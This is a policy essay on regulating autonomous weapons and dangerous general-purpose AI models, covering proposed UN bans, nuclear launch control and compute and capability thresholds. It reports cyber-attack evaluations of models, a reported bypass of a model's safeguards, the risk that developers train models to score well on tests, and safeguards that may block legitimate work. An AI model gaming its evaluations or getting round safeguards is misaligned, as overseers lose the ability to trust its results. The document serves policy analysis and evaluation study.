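One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. A drone that kept learning after launch would be an example, because its test results would describe an earlier version of it. The other ban would cover weapons that target people directly. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes barring states from developing or using a weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or one whose target profile (the pattern its sensors look for) represents a person. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines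 defines those mines in much the same way.

Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within limits on their targets, duration, area of operation and scale of attack. A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene. The ICRC would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that an army uses temporarily to move troops. The bus may be a lawful target during that time, but a weapon that struck it after it returned to ordinary service would kill civilian passengers.

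Only the ban on targeting people is fully independent of test results. The ban on unpredictable weapons depends on testing, and testers can disagree about how predictable a weapon must be. An official with no power to waive that ban could still decide that a doubtful weapon satisfies it.

### Law, blame and dignity

According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what, when or where it will strike. That makes it harder to spare civilians and take feasible precautions, as the law of war requires. The law also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser quoted in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), fears that current technology can't interpret the contextual signals people use to recognize when someone has stopped fighting.

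Russia and the United States reply that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. They have a point about unpredictable weapons, because an attack whose effects nobody can limit is already illegal. A specific ban would mainly make this clear to developers before they spent money on such weapons. The ban on targeting people would add to the law, since current law does not forbid using a machine to select enemy soldiers as such. However, the legal case for that ban depends on a prediction about sensors and software, and would weaken if a system could reliably recognise surrender.

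A second argument for a ban is that there may be no one to convict when a weapon kills unlawfully. Legal duties fall on states and people, not on machines. Suppose a drone kills a farmer whom it has classified as a gunman. To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge. A commander who trusted an approved weapon may have had neither, and the same may be true of the programmer, who wrote the code years earlier. A ban is one way to narrow this gap, but there are others. The state still owes reparation for unlawful harm, and legislators could make it an offence to launch a weapon outside the conditions in which testers had validated it. The need for accountability seems to support strict regulation at least as much as prohibition.

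The argument from dignity doesn't depend on error rates. Its supporters think it wrong for a person to die because a machine matched them to a pattern, without anyone having decided that this person should be killed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called it a moral red line. Sceptics reply that a gunner who shells a map reference never sees the victims, and that a soldier who is killed gains little from an enemy having considered them first. But a gunner can refuse or stop on grounds of conscience, and a machine will not. There is little further proof to offer people who find that difference unpersuasive. The argument also extends beyond the ICRC's line, because a drone that selects a tank also selects its crew. Exempting tanks from the ban makes practical sense, since they are easier to recognise than combatants on foot and civilians rarely drive them.

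Before the November talks, the UN human rights office warned that unless states prohibit machines that target people, armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain them, A News reports. A ban would keep finished weapons off the market, but it would do less to stop a group from building its own from hobby parts.

### Weapons that might spare civilians

Some autonomous weapons may kill fewer civilians than the soldiers they replace. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot has no life to protect, so it need not fire out of fear and can wait until it is more certain. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate made the broader claim that these weapons have "big advantages" for reducing humanitarian harm, but he gave no evidence, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

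The expected benefit of autonomous weapons depends heavily on what they are compared with. Much of it comes from good sensors and precise guidance, which an army can have while still requiring a person to approve each target. Autonomy adds a further benefit where jamming cuts the link to that person. The alternative there may be unguided artillery, which might well destroy more of a village than a drone that attacks only tanks.

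The ICRC's scheme would permit that drone and give up the benefit only for weapons that target people, where recognition is hardest and mistakes are most likely to kill civilians. The humanitarian objection is therefore strong against a ban on all autonomous weapons but much weaker against the narrower one. It would be stronger against the narrower ban if field results showed that machines can tell fighters from frightened civilians carrying tools such as spades.

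### The expert group's text

States have negotiated over lethal autonomous weapons mostly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to formulate the elements of a possible instrument on these weapons, but did not settle whether it would be binding.

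The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is, which it had long failed to do. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in the closing session, according to a United Nations transcript, that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A drone that can complete a mission alone would then count even if its operators had orders to approve every target. This removes one of the easier ways around a rule, but the description only defines which weapons the text covers and doesn't ban them.

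The prohibitions are more limited. The July draft barred the use of weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also called for human judgement and control, and for tests in realistic, varied environments. The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. But the draft did not ban targeting people, and delegations had dropped an earlier provision restricting targets to objects that are military by nature.

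In den Bosch then cut a further paragraph in the final week. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might dilute duties that states already had. Austria regretted the cut because the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A rule that covers only use lets a state build and store a banned weapon, which it would be tempted to use in a crisis.

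Türkiye put on record that the text creates no new obligations and doesn't require constant direct human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. The remaining text is useful mainly as a shared interpretation of existing law.

### The vote in New York and the outcome in Geneva

The General Assembly has been much keener than the expert group, though its resolutions don't oblige anyone to stop building weapons. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, where every member state has a vote, called for negotiations by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the United States, Russia,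 Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. The United States had supported the 2023 resolution, but that was mostly a request for a report.

When the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. An all-night session ended early on 21 November without overcoming Russian objections, according to a Guardian account relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

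The parties settled for a two-year mandate to develop an instrument by consensus. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty remained open, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair, but any party that blocked a treaty in November can block it again in 2028, and the Geneva agreement does not make that less likely.

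| | Vote, October 2026 | What it wants next | Its main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Five years of work on non-binding guidelines | Existing law applies, and experts should clarify how |
| Russia | Against | Further expert discussion | No convincing case for new limits; each state should choose its own form of human control |
| China | Abstained | A mandate acceptable to everyone, and a binding treaty when conditions are ripe | Rules should develop by consensus |
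| States seeking a treaty, such as Austria and Brazil | For | Prompt negotiations on a binding protocol | Separate national readings would weaken the law |

By September, more than 70 states had declared the expert group's text a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). They could negotiate elsewhere, as states did over landmines when consensus failed. South Africa and South Korea have warned against splitting the talks, because a treaty without the main military powers would not bind those most likely to build the weapons. Such a treaty might still influence those powers. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but WGCU notes that over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile.

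Even when a treaty allows no official to waive a prohibition, a government can escape it by withdrawing. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, because they fear a Russian attack.

### China's five characteristics

China's position sounds closer to that of the treaty's supporters than the US position does. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls it calculated ambiguity in Excélsior. Much of the ambiguity is about what China would count as an autonomous weapon.

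In a 2018 paper for the expert group, China listed five basic characteristics of autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn from their surroundings in ways that expand their abilities beyond what people expected. In 2022, China used nearly the same list to define the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons that it said states should prohibit.

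If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban covers hardly any real weapon. A drone that hunts people across a city would escape it if the drone had a working recall signal, or if its software stayed fixed after launch. Armies have little use for a weapon they can't stop, so China could sign such a ban and give up almost nothing. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would cover the same drone whether or not anyone could recall it.

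It helps that China joined the September consensus on the broader description. But delegations adopted it as a working description, and China can still argue for its own list when they decide which of the weapons described should be illegal. A headline that China supports a ban therefore conveys very little unless it specifies which weapons China would ban.

### Nuclear launch

The case for an absolute rule is clearest for nuclear weapons. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people within an hour and nobody could reverse it, and the decision arises so rarely that reserving it for a person is little burden. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to both governments, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had pledged in 2022 to maintain human control over both that decision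 and the actions critical to informing it, but Russia joined neither statement.

These are political commitments, and "human control" could describe anything from an hour's deliberation to an officer confirming a machine's recommendation in seconds. American law adds only a little. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action, but it attached no penalty. A 2023 bill would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would impose a binding ban on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. If it passes, no defence secretary could waive the ban, but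 it would not bind other nuclear powers.

A few strategists have argued the opposite. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested in 2019 that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an automated system to retaliate. Missile submarines are a better answer to that fear. An enemy can't easily find them all, so a president can wait out a false alarm instead of starting a war, and can still strike back if the attack is real.

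A ban on automated launch would still allow nuclear forces to use AI to sort data from warning satellites, find intruders in networks and predict when equipment will fail. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in October 2024 for using AI to inform leaders faster while leaving the decision to a person. The ban should allow all these uses because some of them make an accidental war less likely.

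A program's advice can in practice decide whether a human orders a launch. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted a satellite warning of incoming American missiles and correctly reported it as a false alarm. A well-designed program that checked the satellites against radar might have reached the same conclusion, though people often cite Petrov as proof that a human must stay in charge. A program that reported an attack with high confidence might have led a less stubborn officer to dismiss his doubts. Governments therefore need a rule for the warning as well as the launch. A second source that doesn't share the first one's software should confirm an alert before anyone treats it as an attack.

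### Checking a ban on software

The most practical objection is that nobody can verify compliance with such bans. Unlike missile silos, which inspectors can count, a drone's hardware doesn't show whether it waits for a person's approval before attacking, as with the Altius. Some people propose inspecting data centres for very large training runs, but that would not help much here, because an army can train a targeting model on fairly ordinary computers. A ban would therefore weaken a state that complied while its rival cheated.

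The worry that states will cheat on a ban without inspections has some historical support. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. But states have largely respected the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors either. One likely reason for the difference is that armies had less to gain from breaking the laser ban, because they had other ways to disable an enemy. A swarm that works under jamming could win a battle, so states would have more reason to cheat on a ban.

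A ban on automated nuclear launch is among the easier prohibitions to uphold, because each government already has a strong reason to keep its own weapons from firing by mistake and gains little by secretly automating the decision. For conventional weapons, states would need evidence of compliance. The physicist Mark Gubrud and his colleague Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armed forces keep sealed records of each engagement, including what the operator saw and ordered, and deposit a digital fingerprint of each record with an international body. If someone later alleged a violation, the state could open the record, and the fingerprint would reveal any tampering.

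This would not catch a state that kept no record of an attack or denied having made it. Captured drones would provide some further evidence, since engineers can check them for software trained to recognise people, but the conflicting accounts of Russia's V2U suggest that engineers may disagree about what they find. Violations of limits on targets, area and duration are easier to observe than violations of a rule about who made the decision. Observers can count repeated strikes on people on foot, or repeated attacks far outside a declared area, without reading any code.

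A clear ban also gives lawyers, officers and companies in the states that accept it a rule to cite when they refuse a project, an order or a contract. This effect is strongest in countries with independent courts and a free press, so it does little to reassure those countries that others will comply. The risk of cheating therefore doesn't rule out every ban, but it is a good reason to start with bans that a state would want to keep even if its rival cheated.

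### The ship, the swarm and the model under a ban

The warship's defences would remain lawful under the ICRC scheme because their targets, missiles and drones, are military by nature, the captain activates the system for a limited time and place, and an operator is watching. The system may well count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the expert group's description, which makes no exception for defensive systems.

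The swarm is lawful only while it attacks tanks. A drone that recognised and pursued a soldier climbing out of a burning tank would fall under the ban on targeting people, even if the brigade's commander saw a military need to pursue him. The army should therefore train the drones to recognise vehicles and leave people out of the target profile. The ban on unpredictable weapons would also require tests against scattered tanks. Under China's list, the swarm would be acceptable even if it chased the crew, provided it didn't rewrite its own abilities in flight.

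None of these proposals would restrict the training of a model with cyber abilities, since they all concern conventional or nuclear weapons. A state could still ban some uses of the model without exceptions, and the best candidate is its use against another country's nuclear command and warning networks. An officer whose screens went dark during a crisis might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack, and the model's operators would have no reliable way to tell him otherwise.

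## Capability thresholds for general-purpose models

Supporters of capability thresholds want governments to act when tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability, regardless of who trained it or why. Bans and weapons reviews do not help much when a company trains a model for programming and then discovers that it can break into networks. A ban's drafters must describe a weapon in advance, and a weapons review starts when somebody submits a weapon.

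A recent example supports capability thresholds for general-purpose models. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they expected criminals and adversaries to get models with similar abilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Codebreaking has been military work for centuries, and states used to have to fund it, but in this case the capability apparently emerged from commercial research.

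The danger of a general-purpose model depends on what it can do, not on what its developer intended. An AI office assistant that can take over a power company's network is as useful to an attacker as a program that an army commissioned for that purpose. Acting late is also harmful, because nobody can recall a model once it has been published or stolen. A threshold based on ability also exempts most models, because most lack such abilities.

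### Counting computation

Governments began with thresholds based on computation, a cruder measure than capability. A compute threshold applies to a model once its training exceeds a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments uses about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ that American rules have used.

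A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and an official can roughly check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. A compute threshold can therefore apply before a dangerous ability exists, which is why proposals to cap training by treaty rely on one. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives two reasons why officials in Washington adopted a compute threshold: research had shown that language models improve fairly predictably as developers add computation, and chips are physical objects that officials can count, license and stop at a border.

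| Rule | Figure in operations | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| US rule on AI diffusion (January 2025) | 10²⁶ | Export licences for the trained parameters of unpublished models | Commerce announced its rescission in May 2025 |
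| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption that a model poses systemic risk, with duties to test, secure and report | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's law on frontier AI | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Transparency duties, with a published safety framework for large developers | Applies since January 2026 |

None of these figures marks a point at which models become dangerous. The European rule allows for this more than the others do. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ can argue that it lacks the relevant abilities, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that has them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which can be before training has finished.

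### Why a fixed figure loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would have needed 10²⁵ by early 2026 and would need 10²⁴ by the spring of 2028. The estimate is uncertain, and it covers general language performance rather than skill at breaking into networks, but even a rate half as fast would make a fixed computation threshold obsolete within a few years.

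As training budgets grow, more ordinary commercial models cross a fixed threshold. The threshold then captures large harmless models but misses the most efficient dangerous ones. Regulators can't fix both errors by raising or lowering it, because correcting one makes the other worse.

Much of a model's ability also comes from work that a count of the computation used in its original training may miss. Its developer can let it reason for longer before answering, or connect it to tools that run code. Someone else can train a cheaper model on a strong model's answers to a huge number of questions. This process, known as distillation, lets the cheaper model benefit from computation that its own developer did not perform.

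Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest chips that fit aboard a drone. They also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to recognise radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ would never apply to such systems.

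These examples weaken the claim that rationing chips keeps AI weapons away from a rival. They are weaker evidence against using compute thresholds to find dangerous civilian models, because the drone software was built for war and a weapons review could examine it. A threshold for general-purpose models is meant to catch weapons that nobody set out to build. Compute still works fairly well as a simple way to decide which of these models to test, provided that officials adjust the threshold as results come in and can also test smaller models that look suspicious.

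### Measuring what a model can do

To test whether a model has reached a capability threshold, testers give it a task that would matter in a real attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimated that this would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. That model averaged 22 steps, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. More capable models have appeared since, so these results show roughly when models gained this ability, not how far it has developed.

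A government would still have to decide where on this scale to put its threshold. The number of complete successes is more informative than the average of 22 steps, because an intruder who stops at step 22 hasn't taken over the network. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who succeeded three times in ten and tried five times would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, defenders might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't prove that it could take over a well-guarded network.

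A capability threshold applies later than a compute threshold because testers need a working model. A developer can test versions saved at intervals during training and stop if one crosses the threshold. However, an ability may appear only in the last stages of training, or after release when someone connects the model to better tools. A poor score shows only that these testers, with their tools and budget, didn't get the model to succeed. Someone more skilled might, so a model could be over the threshold without the government knowing.

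Training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, so a compute threshold can fail even when everyone measures compute correctly. A capability threshold is based on something closer to the danger, but it depends on how well testers do their work. Governments can offset some of the weaknesses of each by using compute thresholds to decide which models to test and capability thresholds to decide what to do about them.

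### Levels written by the developer

Companies have written most of the capability thresholds now in use. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, for example, classes a model as "High" for cyber attack if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses and industrial sites. OpenAI's "Critical" level, according to IT Brief New Zealand, applies to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

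OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model at the High capability level. For a model at the Critical level, the company must also have them during development, even if it never plans to release the model, which is a sensible precaution against theft.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the upper level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities. After more tests, it placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It kept the most powerful cyber tools for a limited group. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*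 (2026) adds that the safeguards may mistakenly block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI can therefore release a model that reaches the "Critical" level if it believes its safeguards are good enough. The release may have been justified, but outsiders can't tell from the level alone, because that also depends on how good the safeguards were. A government that wrote such a level into law would have to specify what happens when a model reaches it and who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

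Governments rely on capability thresholds set by developers mainly because developers have access to their models first. Their staff can test unfinished versions and know how to get the best performance from them. Legislators would struggle to define a dangerous level of capability in a statute that had to last ten years. California's law and the EU's code of practice therefore ask large developers to write down their own thresholds and how they will respond when a model reaches them. This creates a conflict of interest, because a company loses money if it finds that its own model is dangerous. A company can also rewrite its framework when a competitor gets ahead, and different companies may define the same label, such as "High", differently.

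### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The United States has tried to create an official threshold without making it compulsory. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA must determine, after consulting other agencies, the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

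A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and officials can choose those partners together, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This is meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers have an equally good tool. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Its tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at designing nerve agents but poor at hacking wouldn't meet the definition.

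The threshold level is secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that the administration had finished the voluntary framework, but it was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that a senior NSA official said the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but that its deputy director would not name the participating companies. People familiar with the review told Politico that it would cover only American developers' top products, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. If so, a cheaper model could go untested even if it matched last year's best.

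Defining models by how they compare with the best current ones has a similar flaw. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* cites intelligence guidance that describes a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance". A model that could break into banks' computer systems in 2026 will no longer fit that description once better models exist, but it could still break into any bank that hasn't updated its software.

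### A voluntary test and an order to withdraw

The Commerce Department acted much more forcefully on 12 June, ten days after the order, when it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company then withdrew both models for all users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce applied the requirement to foreigners of every nationality, although the rule it relied on covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. The department's letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also questions whether sending a prompt and receiving an answer counts as an export at all, since the user never sees the model's code or parameters.

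Here a government treated a civilian product as a military danger, as supporters of capability thresholds say it must sometimes do, but it didn't apply a threshold. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it apparently followed a report from Amazon that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards, and no formal test or agreed level supported it. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) reports that the models were unavailable for nineteen days.

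On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a wider launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that once companies have seen what may happen to one that resists, a programme is voluntary in name only. The Center opposes the administration on most issues, but Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from a position friendlier to the industry.

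Semafor defends the secrecy by arguing that there is not yet much of a method to hide. It says officials are getting an early look at models, and that what they learn about the models' use in attacks is worth keeping from adversaries. That is a reason to classify the test questions, but not the level that brings a model under review. De Mooy compares this to export controls on encryption, where the government published the relevant key lengths but kept its assessment methods secret, so a company could work out its obligations without learning how the NSA broke codes.

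The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out assessments instead. The NSA also spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to use the abilities it is supposed to guard against. An assessor that does no spying of its own would have less reason to welcome a high score.

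Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access before first releasing a covered model or deploying it after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could deploy if the agency missed the deadline. The deadline is a good way to prevent indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing it.

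Congress has not passed the bill, and the current Congress ends in January. For now, the government's other tool is a voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own rules, but the accord's published milestones don't set a capability level at which a company must stop.

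### Europe's military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act sets compulsory rules, but they do not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, which would have been very unlikely to accept EU inspections of their weapons programmes.

The act's military exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military purposes. A company that sells one general-purpose model to both hospitals and armies must therefore still meet the act's duties for that model. If its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the company must normally test it for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A targeting program that an army builds on the same model is exempt as long as nobody uses it for anything else. A system that a defence ministry developed only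 for its own use would also be exempt, however much computation it used.

The exclusion therefore does less harm to capability thresholds than it first appears. European law covers a civilian model before anyone notices that it could be a weapon, and each state's own weapons review has to take over after an army adopts it. This leaves a gap for models that a ministry trains in secret and never sells. If stolen, such a model could be as dangerous as any commercial one, but neither the AI Act nor a review confined to legality would require anyone to measure that danger.

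### The charge that evaluations displace military standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the most serious criticism of capability testing. They accept that AI needs thresholds, but argue that AI companies have replaced engineers' existing strict thresholds with weak ones.

Capability thresholds are modeled on the safety engineering developed for nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, held that experts should estimate the risk and society, through its representatives, should decide how much of it to accept. He proposed that the risk of death from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people already accept in ordinary life. This approach gave engineers a numerical limit that people other than engineers had a say in choosing.

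Safety integrity levels apply the same idea to systems that must work when called upon. A system may fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed at the lowest level, and 0.001 to 0.01 percent at the highest. To show that a system meets its level, engineers prepare a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment.

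According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI developers have borrowed these terms without keeping their meaning. The developers' frameworks refer to models that don't cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the words or attaching a number. Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to set a target, but a safety case is meant to prove that a system has met one. General tests of puzzle-solving or hacking provide little evidence of whether a model can be trusted with intelligence work or target selection. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize the Pentagon's former Task Force Lima for evaluating general-purpose models in this way, and fear that officers will mistake a good result for proof that a system is safe to use.

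They are right about that danger, and the British results show why. A model that takes over a test network in three of ten attempts is alarming to anyone who defends a network. But a safety system that failed seven times in ten would fall far below even the lowest integrity level, which allows one failure in ten. The same score can therefore justify both restricting a model's release and refusing to let an army depend on it.

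Standards based on safety cases can't serve as capability thresholds for general-purpose models. A safety case needs a specific application and a defined environment, and engineers can't calculate a probability of failure on demand without specifying the demand. A general-purpose model has neither a specific application nor a defined environment when its developer finishes training it, because its users, some of whom may be criminals, haven't yet decided what to do with it. Engineers could certify such a model as excellent at summarising contracts, and it would still be able to break into a hospital's computer systems.

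Khlaaf and Myers West anticipate this argument and respond that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and computer crime, and that worries about what models might do on their own are speculative. The first point is fair, though governments did respond to proliferation by controlling materials according to what they could be used for, which is close to a capability threshold. The second point is harder to defend now than it was in 2025, because a government laboratory has since observed a model take over a simulated network and a developer has placed its own product at its highest level of cyber risk.

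Neither reply refutes their argument about who should decide. OpenAI's experts can measure how well Astra finds flaws in software, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk of an attack on hospitals the public should bear. A legislature could set that limit in terms people understand, such as whether a model lets an unskilled person shut down a regional power supply, and leave testers to find out whether a given model crosses it.

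### Thresholds based on effects

Gupta and Reddie would replace compute figures and general tests with a threshold based on effects. They count an AI system as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it has an "objective immediate capability" to do so, whatever its developer intended. Systems that materially help someone else to achieve such effects also qualify. The definition excludes models that would need substantial retraining before they could do any of this, so it would not cover a program that monitors crops, even though an engineer could eventually teach it to find tanks.

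To apply this definition, testers would specify the data, the measure of success, the operating conditions and the hardware for each task. For chemical weapons, they would test whether a model could design a new toxic molecule and propose a workable way to make it, since textbooks can already describe nerve agents. For cyber attack, they would measure how quickly the model produced working exploits in a sealed environment. For targeting, they would test it with degraded sensors and jammed signals. If a dangerous task proved possible on ordinary chips, the Commerce Department would have to revise its export thresholds.

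This is a better basis for a military threshold than FLOP, and it partly answers the objection from safety engineers because each test has a defined task. But a model asked to design a new poison during testing may produce one, so the tests need tight security. The definition is also very broad, since Gupta and Reddie mention logistics and intelligence analysis as possible sources of asymmetric advantage, and good accounting software can improve an army's logistics. As with any capability threshold, officials would have to choose a level for each task. Gupta and Reddie also concede that developers may train models to do well on the tests, and that a central testing body could become a bottleneck.

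Their approach is similar to the British network range. Both measure whether a model can complete a realistic operation, and the range would be closer to what they want if it had active defenders. The more important difference is that they would also test small specialised systems. That makes sense for export controls, where a state wants to know what a rival could build, but for a state's own weapons it would largely duplicate the reviews that defence ministries already carry out.

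### The ship, the swarm and the model at a threshold

The warship's defensive system would trigger neither a compute threshold nor a test for general-purpose models. Software that sorts radar tracks needs a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the navy knows what it is for. A capability test would only confirm that the system can shoot down missiles, which is its intended purpose. Conventional safety standards suit it well. The navy could treat each incoming missile as a demand and limit how often the system may fail to respond, then set a separate, much stricter limit on how often it may fire at a friendly aircraft.

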